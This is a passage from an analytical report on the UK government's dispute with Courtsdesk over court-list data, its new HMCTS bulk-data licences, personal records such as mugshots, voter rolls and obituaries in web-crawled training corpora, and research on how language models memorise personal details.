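Courtsdesk sent HMCTS a report on the pilot in September 2024, and in July 2025 the courts minister, Sarah Sackman, approved a formal licence. While HMCTS was preparing the licence, officials learned that Courtsdesk had used an AI company to build a test feature. On 19 November HMCTS told Courtsdesk that it would get no more data and must delete what it had within a month. Courtsdesk's lawyers prepared to seek judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body acted lawfully, and the government moved the deadline to 9 February 2026.

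The dispute became public that month. The Times reported the deletion order in *MoJ (Ministry of Justice) orders deletion of UK's largest court reporting archive*. On 10 February Sackman told the House of Commons that "there has been no deletion of any court lists". Both the report and her statement were true. In the same debate, which Westminster Brief reproduces, she confirmed that the government had told Courtsdesk to delete its data but said that, as far as she knew, the company had not done so.

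Sackman had a better objection to the phrase "court records", since Courtsdesk held lists and outcomes, not transcripts or case files, and the ministry still had the originals. But those originals were scattered, which made them a poor substitute for a searchable archive. In its letter *Courtsdesk* (2026), the Justice Committee, whose MPs scrutinise the ministry, warned that deletion could make the information inaccessible and asked whether the data would move to the government's planned replacement.

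On 18 February Leahy announced that Courtsdesk would delete the archive the next day. Going to court could have cost £150,000, and if the company lost it would also have had to pay the government's costs. That evening he added that the government's lawyers had written to ask him to hold off while they considered the company's arguments. Darrall, Fox-Davies and Hatcher (2026), who represented the company, called this a reversal in *Bristows acts for Courtsdesk in its challenge*, but as Leahy describes the letter, it was closer to a pause. Sackman (2026) wrote in *Law Reporting* on 27 February that the archive had not been deleted and that she had met Leahy to discuss restarting the service if Courtsdesk could show it would meet the ministry's data-protection requirements.

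In March a Conservative MP asked Sackman to promise that the government would not force Courtsdesk to delete the archive in future. According to Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026), she did not promise this and said Courtsdesk could bid for one of the new licences she was planning. HMCTS opened applications for those licences in July.

### Processor or third party

Sackman told MPs that Courtsdesk had shared at least 700 cases with the AI company, including defendants' addresses and dates of birth, "no doubt for commercial purposes". She said that accredited journalists have to follow reporting restrictions and their own professional codes, and the AI company did not. In the House of Lords the next day, the justice minister Baroness Levitt said that Courtsdesk had received the data "for one purpose only", to share it with genuine journalists. She said Courtsdesk neither asked nor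 told the ministry about the AI work (Hansard, 2026).

Courtsdesk replied that it had hired a contractor to build a safety tool for journalists. It paid the contractor £45,000 a year and barred it in writing from selling or reusing the data. Lord Jackson, a Conservative peer, told the Lords that the engineers had security clearance and worked in an encrypted test environment that wiped itself every 24 hours. Neither side said that anyone had trained a model on the cases.

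The legal argument concerns the phrase "third party". Under the UK GDPR, Britain's main data-protection law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and under its instructions, as a payroll company does for an employer. Article 4(10) excludes processors from the definition of a third party. An employer therefore discloses salary data to a third party if it sells the data to a marketing firm, but not if it sends the data to its payroll company. Lord Keen, who spoke for the Conservatives, asked Levitt whether she accepted that a firm working under a processing agreement was not a third party. Her answer did not address the definition.

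Lord Keen's point is sound but does not settle the case. He called the firm's work "sub-processing", which suggests that Courtsdesk was a processor for HMCTS. If so, the UK GDPR required it to get written authorisation from HMCTS before bringing in another processor. If Courtsdesk was a controller, data-protection law let it choose its own processors, but it still had to keep its promise to HMCTS. That promise did not define "third parties". Because the agreement cites the GDPR, a judge might adopt the narrow legal meaning. In everyday English the phrase covers any outsider, which would have ruled out even an ordinary cloud-storage company. Courtsdesk could have avoided the question by asking HMCTS before the test began.

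A tool for journalists arguably kept to the purpose of the agreement, but the data went to a new recipient. The agreement also restricted recipients because a promise about purpose alone would not have covered such a change.

Sackman told MPs that Courtsdesk had admitted a breach, but Leahy writes that the company never did anything contrary to the agreement. The ministry's data protection officer advised that the incident was not serious enough to report to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, although Sackman asked for a second look. A company can break an agreement without causing a reportable data breach, but the advice makes it harder to argue that the sharing put victims in danger.

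In another written answer on 27 February, Sackman also complained that Courtsdesk had kept data for more than six months. The 2021 terms allowed longer storage if HMCTS authorised it, and HMCTS had received a report in 2024 based on years of the data. Receiving the report did not amount to authorising an archive, but HMCTS had plenty of time to object.

The agreement may no longer have been in force, because the 2021 extension expired in March 2022. Leahy says that HMCTS approved the service in writing dozens of times after that, and that government lawyers then argued that Courtsdesk had no contract or licence and so no contractual rights. Yet the notice to stop had relied on breaches of that agreement. Sackman called the arrangement "too informal, too baggy and too loose".

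### The new licence and the National Archives model

The government now treats looking up a hearing separately from analysing hearings in bulk. Anyone can search its Court and Tribunal Hearings service for free without registering. Sackman told MPs in July that the service has included lists for all criminal courts since 1 April 2026 (*Correspondence from Sarah Sackman KC MP, Minister for Courts and Legal Services*, 2026). Journalists and lawyers who prove their identity can see fuller lists and receive alerts.

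Bulk analysis of the same material now requires a licence. HMCTS (2026) defines "computational analysis" as processing data at a scale that requires a machine, so a person who reads thousands of entries by hand does not need one. Applicants must submit a data protection impact assessment, which sets out the risks to the people in the data and how the applicant will reduce them. A panel chaired by a judge then decides whether to grant the licence, which is free. According to the website Beyond The Vote's summary of Sackman's letter, licensees may keep data only for a limited time and may not let search engines index it or share it with large language models. Depending on its wording, the ban on sharing data with large language models could rule out a tool like the one Courtsdesk was testing.

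HMCTS grants two kinds of licence, according to the Law Gazette. A one-year experimental licence lets developers test an idea but not release the results to customers or the public. A three-year transactional licence allows commercial products. HMCTS will grant only the experimental licence for uses it considers high risk, including fully automated legal advice, predicting decisions for a client, and profiling individuals such as judges.

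HMCTS took this approach from the National Archives' licence for court judgments. The National Archives' *When you need permission* counts training AI on sets of judgments as computational analysis. People don't need permission to read judgments, quote them, download them one at a time or include them in a commercial product.

| | Courtsdesk agreement, 2021 | HMCTS licence, 2026 | National Archives rules |
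|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Magistrates' court lists and registers | Hearing lists, with criminal registers planned | Judgments |
| Who may use it in bulk | Courtsdesk, to serve journalists | Applicants approved by the panel | Applicants approved by the National Archives |
| Condition most relevant to AI | No raw data to third parties | No sharing with large language models | No AI training without a licence |
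| Time limit | Six months, unless HMCTS allows longer | Limits set by the licence | Users must take down judgments that the archive withdraws |

The take-down rule comes from The National Archives' *Open Justice Licence v2.0*, which covers ordinary reuse. Under it, a withdrawn judgment should not stay in circulation the way a sealed American case can. Complying is harder for an AI company that has trained a model on the judgment than for a website, which can delete the page. This is a good reason to require permission before training.

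The National Archives has refused at least one licence application. A developer wanted to let members of the public enter a person's name and find out, yes or no, whether that person had a record for serious crimes, using judgments that were already public. The National Archives' *Transactional and R&D licences* says the application was refused partly because the tool might undermine the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act, under which many old convictions no longer have to be disclosed. The published judgments are also incomplete, so a "no" would not show that the person had no record, and there was a substantial risk of wrong answers. Much the same reasoning would apply to a chatbot that answers the same question, but its developer may never apply for a licence.

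British courts have legal leverage over the reuse of their records that American courts mostly lack. The Open Justice Licence rests on copyright and database right, which the state holds in much of this material, whereas American judicial opinions have no copyright. However, the licence leaves copyright exceptions in place, including one for non-commercial text and data mining. It also does not give users a lawful basis for handling the personal data in a judgment, so they must establish one themselves.

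### What the conditions protect and what they cost

If magistrates acquit a man of theft, the list for his hearing shows his name and the charge, but only the register shows the acquittal. An AI system that had collected only lists could reveal the charge to his next employer without the acquittal. Restricting bulk collection makes that less likely. However, the Ministry of Justice's *HMCTS Third Party Courts Data Licence* (2026), the notice that invited comments on the new licence, says only that registers will be included "in time". Until then, licensees may hold many accusations without their outcomes.

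Licence conditions also depend on companies choosing to apply. Anyone can open the public lists online, and a crawler may be able to copy them too. HMCTS can withdraw data from a licensee that breaks the conditions, but it would first have to find out about a company that copied the lists without applying.

Scrutiny of the courts suffers most, because HMCTS sets the terms for the people who measure its performance. Courtsdesk depended on HMCTS for every record behind its count of unannounced hearings. When the relationship broke down, the company, which had a tiny staff, could not afford to challenge the lawfulness of the agency's actions in court. Leahy's complaint that no independent body reviewed the decision is strong, whatever Courtsdesk did wrong. A researcher who wanted to compare how individual judges sentence similar defendants would get only an experimental licence, and could not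 publish the results, if the panel treated the work as profiling judges.

Levitt told the Lords that journalists could still get all the same material from HMCTS by a "slightly more complicated method". That is true of the documents for any one hearing, but nobody who deletes everything after six months can find patterns across several years. HMCTS could instead require licensees to remove addresses and full dates of birth after six months and let them keep charges, outcomes and reporting restrictions. Reporters could then follow a case over several years, although the archive would still link defendants' names to old charges.

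## Arrest records, obituaries and voter files in web-crawled corpora

The English court service chose Courtsdesk, set conditions and could demand the data back. No one makes such a choice when a developer trains a model on a crawl of the open web that happens to include a sheriff's booking log, a funeral home's death notices and somebody's copy of a state voter roll.

Many of these copies come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded by Gil Elbaz in 2007 that maintains a free web archive. It publishes a new crawl about once a month, typically with more than two billion pages. Some recent models get over 80% of their training data from it, according to *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025). Software picks nearly all of the pages. Common Crawl deliberately removes little, so that researchers can use the data as they like (Mozilla Foundation,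 2024). For instance, it leaves in hate speech for people who study it. That policy is sensible for an archive, but it means that whoever builds a training corpus from the crawl must decide what to do with the booking log.

Some researchers choose such records on purpose. *Mugshot Identification from Manipulated Facial Images* (2012) used 100 booking photos from the website The Smoking Gun to test face recognition. *Judging by Appearances?* (2025), an audit of image-reading models, drew on a collection of more than 44,000 photographs of Illinois prisoners, labelled by race. Critics can ask these researchers to defend their choice, but a developer who trained on a web crawl may not know that it contains mugshots.

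### What auditors have counted

In April 2023 The Washington Post published an analysis of C4, a training corpus that Google made by filtering a single Common Crawl snapshot. Google did not offer C4 for download, so the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit, had rebuilt it. According to Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources*, the reporters began with the 1,000 largest sites, found that these held only 8% of the tokens, then obtained the full list of 15.7 million sites. They ranked the sites by number of tokens and sorted about two thirds of them using an analytics firm's categories.

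Privately run sites with copies of the Colorado and Florida voter rolls ranked 40th and 73rd in C4. They probably ranked so high because such sites tend to give every voter a separate page. C4's filters dropped pages containing any word from a list of obscenities, but would not have dropped a page for listing a voter's name and home address.

Other audits search for text with a recognisable format. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) estimated that C4 contains 7.6 million email addresses and 19.7 million phone numbers, and that RedPajama, a larger corpus, contains 35.2 million and 70.2 million respectively. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 0.07% for birthdays and 0.03% for home addresses in C4's English text. If those are shares of documents, about 110,000 of English C4's roughly 365 million pages contain home addresses.

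According to *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026), developers' own privacy filters mostly use the same kind of pattern-matching, because running a language model over a whole corpus costs too much. Many pretraining datasets have no documentation of personal information. FineWeb-2's developers masked email addresses and public IP addresses in the multilingual corpus. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a model trained partly on FineWeb-2, notes that names and phone numbers may remain. People who find their information in the corpus can fill in an opt-out form.

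In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion image links with captions for training image models. Its makers drew the links from Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2022. In April 2025 the team took a random 0.1% sample and ran a detector for personal information over the captions and any text inside the images. They checked flagged items by eye because the detector was often wrong. They found passports, driving licences and credit cards with their security codes. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, and the caption gave the child's full name and condition.

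Hong and colleagues found 3,770 candidate résumés with a keyword search, and 3,634 of them could still be downloaded. After discarding illegible and fake ones, they had 805. They matched 168 of these to a LinkedIn profile or news report that shared at least three details with the résumé. Scaling up, they estimate that the full dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 résumés of traceable people, which they consider a lower bound. Some of the résumés listed a disability or a criminal record.

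None of these audits counts mugshot or obituary sites, and there appears to be no published count for any training corpus. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, using trained software to sort a cleaned Common Crawl corpus of 200 billion tokens by topic and format. "Crime & Law", which includes law enforcement, made up 3.1% of the corpus. "Nonfiction Writing", which groups obituaries with essays, memoirs and editorials, made up 6.6%. Counting may be difficult because so many of the sites are small. About 18,500 sites supplied more than a thousand documents each, while 14.7 million, probably including small-town funeral homes, supplied fewer.

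Expense is no longer much of a reason not to count these records. Altemir Marinas and colleagues built a full-text index of 1.5 terabytes of FineWeb-2, in four languages, and every search took less than two seconds. Researchers could search such an index for "is survived by" to find obituaries.

### Voter files

American states publish voter rolls so that outsiders can check who is registered. A typical file lists each voter's name, address, age, party and the elections they voted in, but not whom they voted for, according to *Anomaly Detection and Automated Labeling for Voter Registration File Changes* (2021). Ohio posts its file for anyone to download, while Washington gives its list to anyone who asks but bars its use for commercial advertising or solicitation, according to *How Fast Stored Household Assignments Go Stale* (2026).

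Washington's condition is a transmission principle, but once someone reposts the list, a crawler copies the names without the terms. The condition also might not stop an AI company that asked for the list directly, because training a model is not obviously advertising. Courts may not uphold stricter terms. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Boston held that the National Voter Registration Act, which requires states to let the public inspect records of how they maintain their rolls, overrode Maine's ban on publishing voter-roll data online.

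Maricopa County, Arizona, leaves about 4,000 people, typically victims of domestic abuse or stalking, out of its public voter file, according to *Privacy Violations in Election Results* (2023). A crawl made before one of them joined the county's confidentiality programme would still contain their old address.

Still, a model trained on a corpus that contains a voter file may not be able to reproduce it. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) tested models that guess people's race from their names, using North Carolina's public roll. If the models had memorised the roll, they should have done worse on people who registered after training ended. Haiku, one of the models, was right for 81.5% of those later voters and 82.6% of the earlier ones, too small a difference to suggest memorisation.

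### How arrest records go out of date

Suppose police arrest Dale Whitcomb in March 2019 because he resembles a shoplifter on a store's video. The sheriff posts his booking photo that night, a mugshot site copies it by morning, and a crawler copies the mugshot site the same week. In May the prosecutor drops the charge. In 2021 a judge expunges the arrest, and for most purposes Whitcomb may say it never happened. The 2019 crawl still contains his name and the charge, but not the fact that the charge was dropped.

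Police need only probable cause to arrest someone, far less than a court needs to convict. Even official arrest records are often incomplete. In 2006 the US attorney general reported that about half of those in the FBI's system did not include a final outcome.

Official arrest records can also be harder to crawl than the copies on mugshot sites. *From Docket Minutes to Case Trajectories* (2026) describes a Louisiana sheriff's portal that shows a case only to someone who types in an exact identifier, and then returns disconnected pages for the same arrest. Ordinary crawlers don't fill in forms, but they can reach mugshot sites, which give each person a separate page with their name in the title so that search engines will find it. A corpus may therefore contain the commercial copy of an arrest record but not the official record showing that the case was dismissed.

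Many of these sites made money by charging people to take their pictures down. In 2018 California charged the alleged owners of Mugshots.com with extortion, claiming that about 5,700 people had paid them more than $2 million in three years. The state had already banned removal fees by then. Georgia goes further, requiring sites to remove a photo for free within 30 days of a request if the case ended without a conviction. More than a dozen other states have similar laws. But most of these laws restrict only the fees, so a site can still publish the photos and make money from advertising.

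In 2016 the federal appeals court in Cincinnati overruled its 1996 decision and held that people have a privacy interest in their federal mugshots, partly because the internet now keeps such photos in view for years. The ruling interprets the Freedom of Information Act, as did the Supreme Court's 1989 rap-sheet decision, so it does not bind the local sheriffs who take most mugshots.

### Why expungement stops at the courthouse

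Few people who could clear their records do so. Prescott and Starr (2020), in *Expungement of Criminal Convictions*, found that only 6.5% of eligible people in Michigan obtained an expungement within five years of qualifying. The wages of those who did rose by more than a fifth within a year, relative to their earlier trend. Such findings helped the case for "clean slate" laws, under which the state clears eligible records without an application. Pennsylvania passed the first in 2018, Michigan's automatic system started in 2023, and New York's courts have until November 2027 to seal eligible records.

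An expungement order governs how courts and police handle their own files, but it does not make private copies unlawful. Police arrested Lorraine Martin, a Connecticut nurse, on drug charges in 2010, and the state later dropped the case. Connecticut law erased the record and deemed her never to have been arrested. She sued newspapers that kept their stories about the arrest online, but in 2015 the federal appeals court in New York ruled against her. The court held that the erasure changed her legal status but that the reports of her arrest were still true.

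The same reasoning would protect most developers who hold a copy of Whitcomb's page. American privacy statutes offer little more help to people named in such records. Hong and colleagues point out that California's and Oregon's laws exempt information lawfully made available from government records, an exemption that would cover much of a booking log or a voter roll.

Automatic clearing helps far more people than the old system did, but it widens this gap because people may never learn that their records were cleared, and so may not think to ask websites to remove them. Under the old system they knew, because they had to hire a lawyer and go to a hearing. Pennsylvania's courts partly address this by regularly sending their bulk-data customers lists of cleared cases to delete. An AI company that got the same cases from a web crawl is not a customer, so it does not receive the lists, and a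 list would not change a model it had already trained.

Retrieval can worsen the problem. While Whitcomb's case was on the court's website, a chatbot that looked him up could find both the arrest and the dismissal. Expungement removes the court's page showing the dismissal but leaves the mugshot site's page. Even a chatbot that searches carefully and summarises accurately would then report only the arrest.

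### Background checks and chatbots

Companies that sell background checks have dealt with outdated arrest records for decades. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 governs "consumer reports", which cover matters such as a person's credit, character or reputation and help someone decide on credit, insurance, a job or a tenancy. The companies must use reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". They generally may not report an arrest more than seven years old unless the report is for a job that pays $75,000 or more, but they may report convictions of any age. When a report for an employer contains damaging public records, the company must either tell the person or keep strict procedures to ensure that the records are up to date. An employer must show applicants the report before rejecting them because of it, and a landlord who rejects applicants because of a report must tell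 them so afterwards. People can dispute entries about themselves, and the company usually has 30 days to investigate.

These rules would give Whitcomb several chances to correct the record. Whether they apply when an employer asks a chatbot about him depends mainly on what the AI company intends. The Act covers a business that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people, for a fee, "for the purpose of furnishing consumer reports". In *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters* (2019), a state agency in Georgia had looked up a job applicant in a public-records search tool, which wrongly showed a theft conviction. The company's terms forbade using the tool to screen job applicants, and it took steps to enforce them. The appeals court in New York held that the Act did not apply, because the company had not specifically intended to supply consumer reports.

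A general-purpose chatbot whose maker forbids background checks looks much like that search tool, and no reported decision appears to hold otherwise. But a disclaimer is not enough if the marketing contradicts it. In 2013 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Filiquarian, which sold phone apps for searching criminal records. The company suggested in its advertisements that customers use the apps for hiring, but told them in the small print not to. If a company sold a tenant-screening assistant built on the same model as a chatbot, the Act would probably cover that company but not the chatbot's maker.

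Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for other people's content, is another defence that has weakened. In *Henderson v. Source for Public Data* (2022), the appeals court in Richmond refused to apply it to some claims against a site that had bought court records, stripped out details and written its own summaries of the charges. A chatbot does something similar when it condenses a docket into one sentence.

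A landlord who pays for a tenant report must tell a rejected applicant where the information came from, but the rental agent who asked a chatbot about Carol Denby probably owes her no such notice. She may therefore never learn that there was anything to dispute.

### Obituaries as records of the living

An obituary often describes a dozen living people as well as the person who died. It may give the widow's name and maiden name, the names of the children and their spouses, the towns where they live, and the time and church where the family will gather for the funeral. A cause of death can also reveal something about the survivors, as when a parent dies of an inherited disease. One relative usually writes the notice, and the others may not see it until it is online.

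Banks have long used a mother's maiden name as a security question, but public records weaken it. An obituary can state the name directly, and other records can narrow the possibilities. In *Messin' with Texas*, Griffith and Jakobsson (2005) used only Texas birth and marriage records to reduce the uncertainty about the name from about 13 bits (roughly 8,000 equally likely names) to under 6.9 bits (roughly 120) for more than a quarter of the people they targeted.

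Criminals use death notices. Police have arrested burglars who used published funeral times to pick empty houses, and the FTC has warned about callers who pose as the funeral home and demand more money before the service. These crimes happened before language models existed, and removing obituaries from training corpora would not prevent them because criminals can read the published notices directly.

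Copying obituaries was a business before AI. In 2019 Canada's Federal Court ordered a company called Afterlife to pay C$20 million for reposting more than a million obituaries and photographs. The company sold flowers and virtual candles alongside them. The families won under copyright law because they had written the notices and taken many of the pictures.

Language models have made a different version of this trade easier. Mia Sato's *The unsettling scourge of obituary spam* (The Verge, 2024) reported on Brian Vastag, a former journalist whose friend Beth Mazur had died. Websites seeking search traffic published obituaries, apparently machine-written, that announced both their deaths, although Vastag was alive. Removing Mazur's real obituary from a training corpus would not have helped him, because the names come from recent posts and searches about a death, and any model that has learned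 to write in the style of an obituary can produce the rest.

Training data could cause harm if, for example, a chatbot with web search turned off told a fraudster a widow's maiden name. There seems to be no documented case of this, and the fraudster could usually find the original obituary faster. Fake obituaries may be a bigger problem for future models, since crawlers collect them along with the real ones.

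### The case for keeping these records

Arrest logs exist partly so that police cannot hold people in secret, and they still help people check on the authorities. *From Docket Minutes to Case Trajectories* used the Louisiana portal to determine who was in jail awaiting trial and for how long. *Voting From Jail* (2022) compared jail booking records from 42 states with the records of 196 million registered voters to study whether detention keeps eligible people from voting. The study also shows how easily someone can link an arrest to a home address and a political party.

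Voter rolls have political as well as scholarly uses. VoteRef, an online database run by the Voter Reference Foundation, serves activists looking for voter fraud, according to American Oversight, a watchdog group critical of those activists. People who doubt the activists' claims may still want outsiders to be able to check the rolls. Historians use rolls that are several decades old. From 1900, California's counties printed lists of voters with their addresses, parties and occupations. Digitised lists from 1908 to 1968, combined with three censuses, give historians 57 million records, according to *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020). Family historians also rely on obituaries, which many families publish hoping that distant relatives will find them.

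Most of this work relies on searchable archives, and hardly any of it requires a chatbot that can reproduce the entries. A developer could leave bulk mugshot pages and voter rolls out of a corpus without affecting the Louisiana researchers, who used the portal. News and history are harder to separate from arrest records. A filter that removed every page about an arrest would also remove reports of police officers charged with assault and accounts of how police in Montgomery, Alabama, came to take Rosa Parks's booking photo in 1956.

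## What models retain about people named in their training data

Finding a booking log in a training corpus does not tell a developer whether a model trained on it can repeat the log. Every token slightly changes the model's weights, but testers cannot extract most passages. Researchers have to decide what counts as memorised before they can work out which personal details survive training.

### What counts as memorised

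A model has memorised a passage verbatim if it can reproduce the exact characters. In the standard test, researchers prompt the model with the text that came before a detail in the original document and check whether it supplies the detail. Suppose a court notice reads "Respondent Elena Marsh, who has no lawyer, can be reached at", followed by a phone number. The tester enters everything through "at" and compares the model's next digits with the real ones. Most testers use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt gives the same answer every time. The test shows what a model has stored, but it is not a realistic attack, because anyone who has the notice up to that point probably has the phone number too.

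Extractable memorisation is a narrower idea. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, call a passage extractable only if there is evidence that the model learned it rather than guessed it, and if someone could get it out in a realistic number of attempts. If the model produces the passage with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

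1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a passage on each attempt, it needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of producing it at least once. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on *The Da Vinci Code* and found evidence that it had memorised 68.5% of the book. Only 12.3% would appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. At a thousand attempts a second, the least likely of the memorised passages would take several times the age of the universe to appear.

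A model can also know a fact about someone without being able to quote any document. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, treats such a fact as a link between a person, a property and a value, for example Dale Whitcomb, "arrested for" and "shoplifting". The method puts the true value and 100 false ones into the same sentence and measures how probable the model finds each version. A model might favour "shoplifting" only because it is a common charge, so Staufer also runs the sentence with scrambled versions of the person's name. With the settings in the study, the score for each value simplifies to

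score = average NLL with scrambled names − NLL with the real name

Negative log-likelihood (NLL), which training reduces, is the sum of −log p over the sentence's tokens, where p is the probability the model assigns to each token. The model passes if the sentence has a lower NLL with the true value than with any of the false ones.

The result depends heavily on how strict the count is. Staufer used eleven wordings of each fact. Llama 3.1 8B scored 38.8% for well-known people when the measure was how consistently the true value ranked first across those wordings. The figure rose above 80% when one successful wording was enough. The lenient count is more likely to include lucky guesses, but it is closer to what a persistent user could achieve by rephrasing a question.

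### Early extraction experiments

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that outsiders could recover training text without having the documents. They generated 600,000 passages with GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, then selected 1,800 that looked memorised and confirmed 604 of them against the training data. About 13% of the 604 contained individuals' names or contact details. One included a person's name, email address, phone and fax numbers and physical address.

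The 13% is a share of the memorised passages the team found, not of the people in the corpus. Some passages came from a single document, which may be a concern for anyone named in one court file, although a single document can repeat a string dozens of times. A docket does this when every entry names the same party.

In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas and colleagues (2023) studied fine-tuned models, which developers have trained further on a smaller collection of text. One collection contained judgments from the European Court of Human Rights, which often describe applicants' lives in detail. The researchers collected personal details from text the models wrote freely, asked the models to fill in details missing from a sentence, and gave them lists of candidates to choose from. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*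 (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lukas and colleagues found that leakage grew with repetition and model size, and that it persisted after they removed personal details they could detect or used a training method designed to protect privacy.

In 2026, *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* applied the standard test to Pythia, a family of open models. Pythia's training corpus, the Pile, is public, so the text before each detail could be looked up. A manual check of 1,750 detections left 483 genuine email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (numbers that identify devices on the internet). Each model was then prompted with up to 80 of the tokens preceding each detail. The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the details exactly, while the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%.

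The type of detail mattered at least as much as model size. The largest model completed almost 20% of the email addresses but only 3% to 5% of the phone numbers, depending on the format. Some of the completed email addresses may have been guesses, because an address built from a name in the prompt is easy to guess and the team did not run the same test on addresses the models had never seen.

### Memory or guesswork

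Suppose a prompt mentions Maria Lindqvist, whose email address is "maria.lindqvist@gmail.com". A model could produce this address even if it was not in the training data, because many people's addresses follow that pattern. Luo and colleagues argue that this kind of completion explains most reported leakage.

Researchers tested three multilingual models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. They measured the cue in each prompt as the length of the longest string of characters it shared with the email address or phone number, divided by the length of that address or number. In the standard test, the largest model reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. For email addresses, the cue averaged 0.90 when the model succeeded and 0.50 when it failed. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Many of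 the successful phone prompts contained a fax number or extension that differed from the answer by only a digit or two.

When Luo and colleagues looked only at prompts with weak cues, recovery fell to nearly zero in every language. Given strong cues, the models could also complete details from pages outside their training data, which they could not have memorised. When the researchers gave models a person's name and asked for the email address, about 80% of the correct answers were at common public providers, especially Gmail.

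This is good evidence that earlier tests exaggerated memorisation of email addresses and phone numbers. It doesn't show that models rarely memorise other kinds of personal details, because Luo and colleagues did not test accusations, diagnoses or court outcomes. Excluding every strong cue can also miss real memorisation, since a model may have memorised an address that it could have guessed anyway.

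To separate memorisation from guessing, Cooper and colleagues ran the same test on comparable text that the model could not have seen. They tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model with a public corpus, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the end of its training data and 5,000 from after. Given a 50-token prompt, the model reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the passages it had trained on and 1.84% of the unseen ones, so guessing could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. When it had to supply 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, so nearly all of the exact matches reflected memorisation. *Who Gets Counted?* used the same logic to compare earlier and later North Carolina voters.

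Most personal details are short, so a claim that a model has leaked one needs a baseline for how often the model would guess it correctly without having memorized it. That baseline depends on the detail. A model can often guess someone's nationality from a surname, but it has almost no chance of guessing a bank account number. Cooper and colleagues warn that a passage one method cannot extract may still be in the weights.

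For someone hiding from a stalker, a correct address is dangerous whether the model memorized it or guessed it. The remedy depends on which happened, because removing the address from future training data does not stop a model from guessing it.

### Court biographies planted in a corpus

Researchers can separate memorization from guessing more cleanly if they control a model's training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained a set of open models on ordinary web text and inserted documents in known numbers of copies. Some of these were the opening sentences of judgments from the European Court of Human Rights, which introduce the person who brought the case and so served as biographies. Others were biographies of invented people, each with a nationality, birthplace, birth date, university, occupation, email address and ID number.

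Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each text to appear between 0 and 256 times, and removed matching pages from the rest of the corpus to keep the counts accurate. The biographies with no copies are the baseline the Pythia test lacked. If a model succeeded only because of clues in the prompt, it should do about as well on biographies it had never seen.

Repetition greatly increased recall. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, recovered close to 100% of the details in biographies that appeared 16 times, if the prompt contained all the preceding text. This held for both the court biographies and the invented ones. The result is compatible with Luo and colleagues' near-zero figures if most of the contact details they tested were rare in the corpus.

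The success rate fell sharply when the prompt gave only a name, as a landlord or employer would. Wei and colleagues could run this test only on the invented people, because the court biographies did not label details consistently enough. The figure of nearly 100% is therefore not the chance that a chatbot will answer a question about a real applicant.

### Repetition, size and prompts

How well a model memorises a text depends partly on the number of copies relative to the size of the corpus, because training on billions of other tokens between copies changes the weights. When Wei and colleagues planted the same biographies in 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, the model memorised them less well. Timing also mattered. Smaller models had forgotten the planted texts by the end of training if the texts appeared only in the first quarter, while models retained more when the texts appeared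 in the last quarter than when they appeared throughout.

Repetition is a weaker predictor of which names a model memorises during fine-tuning. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries and tried to extract the names of patients and other people. The number of times a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often they extracted it. Details in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when the team made the training adjustments about ten times larger. Szep and colleagues suspect that the surrounding text and a name's usefulness to the task matter more than frequency.

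In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) help explain why models retain some details. They fine-tuned models on invented job applications in which each applicant had a portal number. When the numbers followed a simple rule, the models learned the rule and stored almost no individual numbers. When the rule was too hard to learn, the models could improve only by linking each number to its applicant. Docket and account numbers are similarly hard to derive from the rest of a document. Fine-tuning also typically goes through a small collection several times, so models repeatedly see even details that appear only once in the files.

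Larger models usually memorise more from the same exposure. The 8-billion-parameter Hubble model memorised text from fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter version needed, and the Pythia results fit this pattern. But tests do not always recover more from larger models. In Staufer's test of lesser-known people, Llama 3.1 8B scored 22.4% and the 70-billion-parameter version scored 18.7%. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent effect of size once they stopped fine-tuning at the point where the model performed best on held-out data.

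Prompts that repeat the original wording of the training text are often better at extracting information than prompts that only add facts. Hubble models could complete an invented person's ID number when given the biography that preceded it, but not when given the name alone. Staufer found that the models were less likely to recall a fact about someone when the prompt added other true facts in wording that didn't match the passage they had learned.

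Varied wording during training has the opposite effect. Wei and colleagues trained another model on many paraphrases of the invented biographies. When the number of copies was high, the 8-billion-parameter version answered name-only prompts more accurately than the model trained on identical copies. A fact that many people retell in their own words is therefore easier to recover with an ordinary question.

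### A docket entry and a news story

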